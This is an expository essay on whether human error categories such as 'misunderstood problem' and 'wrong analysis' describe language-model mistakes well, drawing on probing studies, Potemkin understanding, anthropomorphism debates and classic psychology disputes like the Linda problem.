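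A condition can also be readable from a model's activations without affecting its answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested everyday questions with an unstated condition, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Using probes, they predicted whether the condition applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. When they copied in activations from a version of the question that stated the condition, the odds of the correct answer over the tempting one rose by a factor of about 600 in Qwen3-14B but barely changed in GPT-OSS-20B.

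The same difficulty arises when a technical response doesn't account for "at least 200 eggs". Even if a probe finds this limit in the model's activations, the model could have failed to use it when interpreting the question or overlooked it when checking 157. A labeller could not tell from the probe alone which happened.

Locating the faulty step in a long response is harder still. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems from two Qwen3 models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted the solutions from successive points to find the step after which the model almost never reached the correct answer. No single probe they tested found that step more accurately than a rule that predicted a late step from the response's length alone.

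For the larger model, two of their probes also ranked the same kinds of failure in opposite orders. One usually scored solutions ruined by a single step higher than solutions that remained recoverable, while the other usually scored them lower. Both probes read activations from the same layers, but the researchers had trained them differently. These categories concern whether a solution could still succeed, not whether the model misread the problem, but a probe trained to separate misreadings from wrong analyses could have the same weakness.

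### How far reading and solving separate

The best-supported division in models' internal activity is between setting up a calculation and carrying it out. The evidence for it comes from school word problems and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Experiments on the same kind of problem also give good evidence of a stage in which models choose operations. None of these experiments covers university mathematics, engineering or programming, and none has isolated a misreading and shown that it caused a wrong answer.

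A model may still be interpreting a question while it solves it. These models process text from left to right, so the activations for a question's words don't depend on what the model writes afterwards. If a model answers 157 in 18 of 20 attempts at the egg problem and 313 in the other two, its activations for the words "at least 200 eggs" are the same in all 20, apart from rounding. The attempts must diverge later, as the model writes its working and uses those words in some attempts but not in others.

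To show that a misreading caused the answer of 157, researchers would have to find that point and restore only the information about the lower limit. They would then check whether the answer changed to 313, and whether attempts that stated the limit but used a bad method stayed wrong. If both happened, researchers would have internal evidence for the distinction between a misunderstood problem and a wrong analysis, which labellers now draw from the text.

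## Whether the labels treat models too much like people

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that the lower limit on the eggs had dropped out before the model chose 157. They could report this without ever writing that the model "misunderstood" the question, a word people normally use of one another. There is an argument that they should avoid it, along with the other labels for human errors. It has four premises:

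1. The labels come from the study of human problem solving.
2. They name causes inside the solver, such as a failure of comprehension.
3. Teachers can learn a lot from such labels because people share those causes.
4. Language models may make the same errors for other reasons.

If all of this is true, the labels could explain a model's errors wrongly and lead evaluators to expect the wrong errors next.

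### Borrowed words

The labels come from education, and researchers still borrow from it. Newman developed her categories by interviewing schoolchildren. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, adapted their five categories from a scheme for students learning to program. The five are careless slips, knowledge gaps, misconceptions, wrong choices of procedure, and "structural blindness", a failure to distinguish the parts of a problem and see how they interact.

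A borrowed word can still be accurate. Engineers talk about metal fatigue without thinking that steel gets tired, because they define the term by how cracks grow under repeated loading. The argument holds only if people carry over the human explanation along with the word.

Some researchers describe a model's errors in terms of its thinking. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sorted thousands of failures with ErrorMap, a method in which an LLM summarises each error. They instruct the LLM to "focus on model thinking", as in "the model failed to recognize fact X", and not on "technical execution", such as selecting the wrong answer. But the LLM has to infer that thinking from what the model wrote.

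In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested a check on this habit. He argued that a programmer who has called a routine UNDERSTAND should rename it something like G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. The check also works on error categories. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude from the errors they call "specification misinterpretation" that models need better contextual understanding. If the category were called G0034, the finding would be that many responses ignore or contradict part of the request. That finding is still useful, but better understanding is no longer the obvious remedy, since a model could also lose track of a requirement while writing a long answer.

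Yang and Li's experiment shows that a wrong answer can fit a label such as "misconception" without having the cause the label names. They asked models to write particular kinds of wrong answers, which might one day help to train teachers, and included the correct answer in the prompt in eight of the nine versions of the experiment. For slips, misconceptions and wrong choices of procedure, one of the researchers judged that between 77% and 92% of the responses matched the request. The models wrote the successful "misconceptions" because they were instructed to, so these answers read like faulty ideas but aren't evidence that the models held them.

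Knowledge gaps were the hardest to produce on request. In 424 of 540 attempts, the response expressed ignorance or uncertainty, which the researchers didn't count as a usable wrong answer. A model can evidently write that it isn't sure of an answer even when that answer is in its prompt.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common human-like descriptions of models have become. They used a small language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a system better than "it". Among abstracts that mention LLMs, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. These figures don't show that the wording led any researcher to a false conclusion.

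### Labels that describe only the response

One reply is to keep the labels but drop the claim about what causes the errors. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) do this in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which covers accidents involving agents (AI systems that use tools such as browsers to act for a user). They define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, and explicitly don't assume that agents have human-like cognition.

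Their four categories are observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. In their example, a coding assistant adds payments through Stripe, an online payment service, to a web application. Overlooking an existing payment route in the code is an error of observation. Not realising that subscribers have to pay repeatedly is an error of understanding. Building a new form for card details when Stripe offers a safer one is an error of decision-making, and leaving out error handling is an error of execution.

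These categories are hard to apply without making a claim about causes. A reviewer can see that an assistant added a duplicate payment route, but not whether it missed the old route or found it and didn't work out what it was for. Ezell and colleagues also list cognitive errors among the causes of an incident, so they must mean more by the term than a description of the output. They are more careful when they treat the categories as hypotheses for investigators to test against the agent's logs.

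The labels "misunderstood problem" and "wrong analysis", as defined at the start, describe a written response, so the argument about hidden causes doesn't apply to them. But these labels explain very little. An evaluator who has established that a response solves the egg problem as if it had no lower limit still needs other evidence to predict what the model will do with the next problem.

### Why the labels work for pupils

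A good deal of that evidence exists for people. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on a long line of research that traces students' errors to incorrect procedures, which produce the same mistakes repeatedly.

A programming question in Bauer (2026), *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, shows why this is useful. A Python program creates an empty list called `lst` and then tests `len(lst) > 0 and lst[0] == 1`. The first condition is false, so Python never evaluates the second. A student who believes that `and` always evaluates both sides will expect an error, because an empty list has no first item. The same student should make the same mistake with similar programs, so a teacher can use one answer to predict many others.

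Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a general account of why this works. They represent an understanding of a concept as a function f that marks each possible use of the concept as valid or invalid. The correct understanding is f*, and F_h is the set of understandings that people might have. A set of test questions S is good enough if

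$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

In other words, any person who answers all the questions in S correctly has understood the concept. A short test can meet this condition because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

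A teacher can often tell from one wrong answer which misunderstanding a pupil has, because only a few misunderstandings are common. But many human errors are less orderly, as Marriott's two hundred answers to a single subtraction show.

### Whether models go wrong in the same way

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a model may understand a concept in a way no human would. They tested seven models, all now old, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built.

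The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misjudged about 28% of examples, compared with the half they would have misjudged by guessing. They also failed 40% of the example-writing tasks and 40% of the example-editing tasks.

This is weaker evidence of a difference from people than it first appears, because the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They relied on their own judgement that anyone who could define these concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. But most teachers have met pupils who can recite a definition and not use it. The researchers grant that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it, so they also tried a stricter test, which required some correct classifications as well as a correct definition before they credited a model with understanding. When a model met that test, its later answers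 were only modestly better.

Their theory also allows for more difference between models and people than they suggest. They state that tests designed for people are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible understandings. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. A test would still work if every possible misunderstanding in a model produced a wrong answer somewhere in S, even if those misunderstandings were nothing like human ones.

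Inconsistency is a more serious difficulty for error labels. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent with what it had written in 32% of cases, and o3-mini's in fewer than 2%. Calling an error a misconception implies that the solver has a stable but wrong idea, and GPT-4o often had no stable idea.

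Other studies compare models' errors with students' more directly. Bauer cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models' errors on mathematics problems didn't match the pattern of students' errors. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* reports that a model trained to have a student's misconception applied it to problems where it didn't belong, and got some of those wrong as a result.

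*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compared three models with 267 first-year physics students on a test about relative motion. GPT-5.2 consistently got the first question wrong. The researchers traced this to the word "comoving", an artefact of translation, whereas the same failure in a student would suggest a misconception about motion. They replaced the word with "attached" and reported only the results with the new wording. This case counts against treating a model's consistent error as a student's misconception, but the label "misunderstood problem" fits it well because the model misread a word.

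Models may also make errors for reasons that no list made for pupils would include. Ibrahim and Cheng cite research by McCoy and colleagues, who found that models' performance depends on how probable a task or example is, because models are trained to predict text. An evaluator using a teacher's list might attribute an error on an improbable task to a difficult concept and try to explain the concept better. Ibrahim and Cheng worry that describing errors in human terms suggests only the remedies that would help a human.

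Labellers also rely on a model's written working. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop treating such working as a record of thought. In one of their experiments, small models learned to solve mazes from examples that included the steps of a standard search algorithm. Other models learned from examples with steps from a different maze. Both kinds of model solved new mazes well, and accuracy dipped only when the training examples mixed correct and swapped steps. A labeller reading the working of a model trained on swapped steps might find many misread walls that had no effect on the path the model chose.

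Those models wrote irrelevant steps because researchers had trained them to, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary models do the same. Kambhampati and colleagues also retrained general-purpose Llama and Qwen models to answer questions. Models trained on incorrect steps paired with correct answers did better than those trained on correct steps. This is a good reason not to assume that useful steps must be correct, but it doesn't show that the errors in a wrong response have no effect on its answer.

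Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some working will make sense to a reader, but think this may be accidental. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) also denies that the steps have a meaning users can rely on, but allows that researchers who study a model's mechanism might be able to interpret them. However, an accident seems unlikely in cases like the answer of 157 to the egg problem.

### Competence unlike ours

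Human labels could still be true of models, even though there are good grounds to think that models sometimes err for reasons people don't. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against denying that a model has an ability just because it exercises that ability in an unfamiliar way. They argue that a model with a general method for adding numbers is competent at addition even if people use a different method. By the same reasoning, a model could read a question correctly, or misread it, through a process quite unlike ours.

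They also warn against inferring too much from failure. They describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the user chooses. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars, and has to get larger jars because the "____" were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". A labeller could fairly say that the first answer misreads the sentence, but would be wrong to add that the model couldn't understand it, since it only needed more processing.

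The same point may apply to some of the failures Mancoridis and colleagues found. A model that knows what a haiku is can still fail to complete one because it counts syllables badly. Millière and Rathkopf would call counting an auxiliary demand, something the task requires besides the ability the test is supposed to measure.

One objection is that human categories should suit models best, because human thought is our only clear example of thinking in language and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human categories. They would use these categories as a guide to what to look for, and revise them as researchers learn how models work.

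The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the use of mental words for machines differently. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. Dennett judged the stance by whether its predictions succeed. He reported hearing a programmer complain that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, although no part of the code contained that thought. On this view, an evaluator may say that a model misunderstood a question if saying so helps to predict its other answers.

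The stance predicts behaviour by assuming that the system acts sensibly, so it is least helpful for mistakes, which are what error labels describe. Dennett discussed a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter, and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. We can predict that the boy will be surprised and hand over two more cents when the customer points this out. It is much harder to say what he believed when he made the mistake, and Dennett doubted that such questions always have an exact answer.

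### The same dispute about people

Psychologists were arguing about how to classify such mistakes long before language models existed. In 1962 Mary Henle published a study in which graduate students read short arguments set in everyday stories and judged whether the conclusions followed. In one story, a woman says that it is important to talk about things on our minds, that household problems are on our minds, and that it is therefore important to talk about them. The conclusion follows, but one student denied it, arguing that talking about such things is important only if they worry us.

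Henle thought that students like this one had taken on a different task, judging whether the conclusion was true, rather than reasoned badly. She traced other apparent errors of logic to premises that the students had reworded, left out or added. This kind of explanation can excuse almost any error, and she later wrote that she had never found one she could unambiguously attribute to faulty reasoning.

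The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Linda, an invented woman who is bright and outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who devised the problem, thought that people judge by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, which would be a wrong analysis in the terms used for models.

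Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that many people were answering a different question. They found that people gave "probable" nonmathematical meanings, such as "plausible", and it is reasonable to find the fuller description of Linda more plausible. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, made a similar case about the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes everyone in either group, and someone could read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way.

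Rewording the Linda problem did not show whether people had misunderstood it or analyzed it wrongly. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were in each group, far fewer people made the error. They took this as evidence that "how many" had made the meaning clear. But picturing 200 women also makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other, so the improvement is also consistent with people having understood the original question and analyzed it wrongly.

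Hertwig and Kahneman then designed a test together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published it as *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001). Asking for numbers of women did not remove the error on its own. The error disappeared when they also used less ambiguous phrases, such as "bank tellers who are feminists", and removed the unrelated items around the two descriptions. Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted the results differently.

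The philosopher Donald Davidson explained why such disputes are so hard to settle. What a person says depends on both what they believe and what they mean by their words, but a listener hears only the words. In one of his examples, a friend sees a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different place on each. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or may have seen it correctly and use "yawl" for what others call a ketch.

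Suppose a response says that 11 whole numbers lie strictly between 10 and 20, when there are 9. The solver may have taken "strictly between" to include 10 and 20 and counted correctly, or may have known that it excludes them but added 1 to the difference instead of subtracting 1. The answer supports both explanations equally, as 30 did in the car problem. Some further questions can distinguish between them.

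| Follow-up question | Answer if the solver includes the ends | Answer if the solver's rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How many whole numbers lie strictly between 30 and 50? | 21 | 21 |
| List the whole numbers strictly between 10 and 13. | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11, 12 |
| Is 10 strictly between 10 and 20? | Yes | No |

Questions that depend on the same phrase but not the same rule can help show whether the solver misunderstood the problem or analyzed it wrongly. More questions of the original kind would never help with this, however many the solver got wrong.

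Even then, the evaluator has to assume that the solver uses the phrase consistently. Davidson thought that all interpretation rests on assumptions like this, because we can work out what someone means only if we take them to be mostly consistent and mostly right. Such assumptions are usually safe with people but need checking with a model, because a model that excludes 10 in one conversation may include it in the next, as GPT-4o's contradictions suggest. An evaluator should therefore ask each question several times. If the answers vary at random, the model has neither a settled misreading nor a settled wrong rule, and each label can apply only to the individual response.

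### Failures, categories, causes and remedies

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) separates four levels that researchers often treat as one. The egg problem can illustrate them.

| Level | Example | How a researcher can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure | A response answers 157 | Compare it with the answer key |
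| Researchers' category | Ignored condition | Read the response and apply the scheme |
| Hidden failure mode | Whatever led the model to leave out the limit | Only indirectly |
| Remedy | Repeat the limit at the end of the question | See whether fewer responses answer 157 |

The complaint about human labels applies to inferring a hidden failure mode from a category. Arbuzov and colleagues call categories a noisy proxy for these modes, and point out that nobody has independently measured how well the two match. Researchers' choices also affect the number of categories. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues arrived at 17 with settings that allowed no more than 25, so 17 isn't a count of the separate things that go wrong inside models.

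Remedies don't match categories one to one. A Python interpreter can prevent errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates, which a labeller might put in four different categories. One category can also need several remedies. Some responses that ignore a condition might improve if the question repeated it, and others only if the model checked its answer.

An evaluator can use the controls described earlier to test whether a category predicts which remedy will work, without identifying the hidden cause. But the result may not hold for a new model or a different kind of problem. An evaluator who knew why a remedy worked could better predict when it would work again.

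### Three ways to word one finding

How much an evaluator claims depends on the wording as well as the evidence. Suppose that in the earlier example, where repeating the lower limit nearly eliminated the answer 157, the wrong responses had never used the limit. An evaluator could report these results in at least three ways.

| Wording | What it commits the author to | What would count against it |
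|---|---|---|
| "The model misunderstood the question." | The model formed a wrong interpretation, and this led to its answer | Without any reminder, the model says that the friend can't have 157 eggs |
| "Most responses solve the problem without its lower limit." | The written work fits a different problem | The working uses the limit and goes wrong elsewhere |
| "The model answered 157 in 18 of 20 attempts, and in 1 of 20 when the question repeated the limit." | These results, with these prompts | A mistake in the counting, or a failure to get similar results again |

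The mental wording is the most informative if true, because it leads us to expect the same mistake in other answers that depend on the limit. It is also the easiest to get wrong. Someone who accepts Dennett's view can use it to claim only that the model's answers are what one would expect from a solver who had misunderstood the problem. But even that claim covers answers to other questions, which the 20 attempts don't test.

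Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends describing models' abilities in functional terms and not treating fluent writing as evidence of beliefs or desires. The wording about the lower limit comes close to following this advice. It identifies the missing condition, which helps anyone looking for a remedy, and readers can check it against the responses.

The purely behavioural wording is the safest, but it depends on the other wordings more than it seems to. The evaluator could have changed the question in many ways, and chose to repeat the limit because the model seemed to have overlooked it. This supports Ibrahim and Cheng's view that researchers should keep using human comparisons as a source of ideas but also look for explanations with no human counterpart. "Misunderstood" can be a good first guess, but before publishing it as a finding, an evaluator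 should at least ask the model, in a new conversation that includes the original question, whether the friend could have 157 eggs.
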